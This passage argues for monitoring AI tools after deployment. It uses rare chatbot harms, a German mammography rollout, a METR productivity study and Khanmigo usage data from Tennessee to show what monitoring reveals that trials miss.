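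Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a medical chatbot gave dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, there is a 94% chance that a trial with 600 conversations would include no such conversation. A company that monitored a million conversations after release could expect about 100 cases. Monitoring can also continue when the model changes. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, for example, examined AI in breast screening while clinics across Germany were using it.

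In a report on a survey about AI and productivity, METR (2026) describes observational data as plentiful, fairly cheap to collect and broad in the work it covers, but hard to interpret because users choose when to use AI. Surveys are also cheap, but people find it difficult to answer complicated questions about quantities. Programmers in a METR study thought AI had reduced their working time by 20%, when it had actually added 19%.

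Monitoring is better at showing how people use a tool. The records from Tennessee showed that students rarely asked Khanmigo for help, which no one could have learned from their test scores alone. Khan Academy had noticed the same thing, and in January 2026 it made the tutor open automatically when students start an exercise. Comparing scores before and after wouldn't establish whether this change helped, because other things may have changed too. But Khan Academy could open the tutor automatically for a randomly chosen half of its users and compare the two groups, which would cost far less than a new trial in 18 schools.
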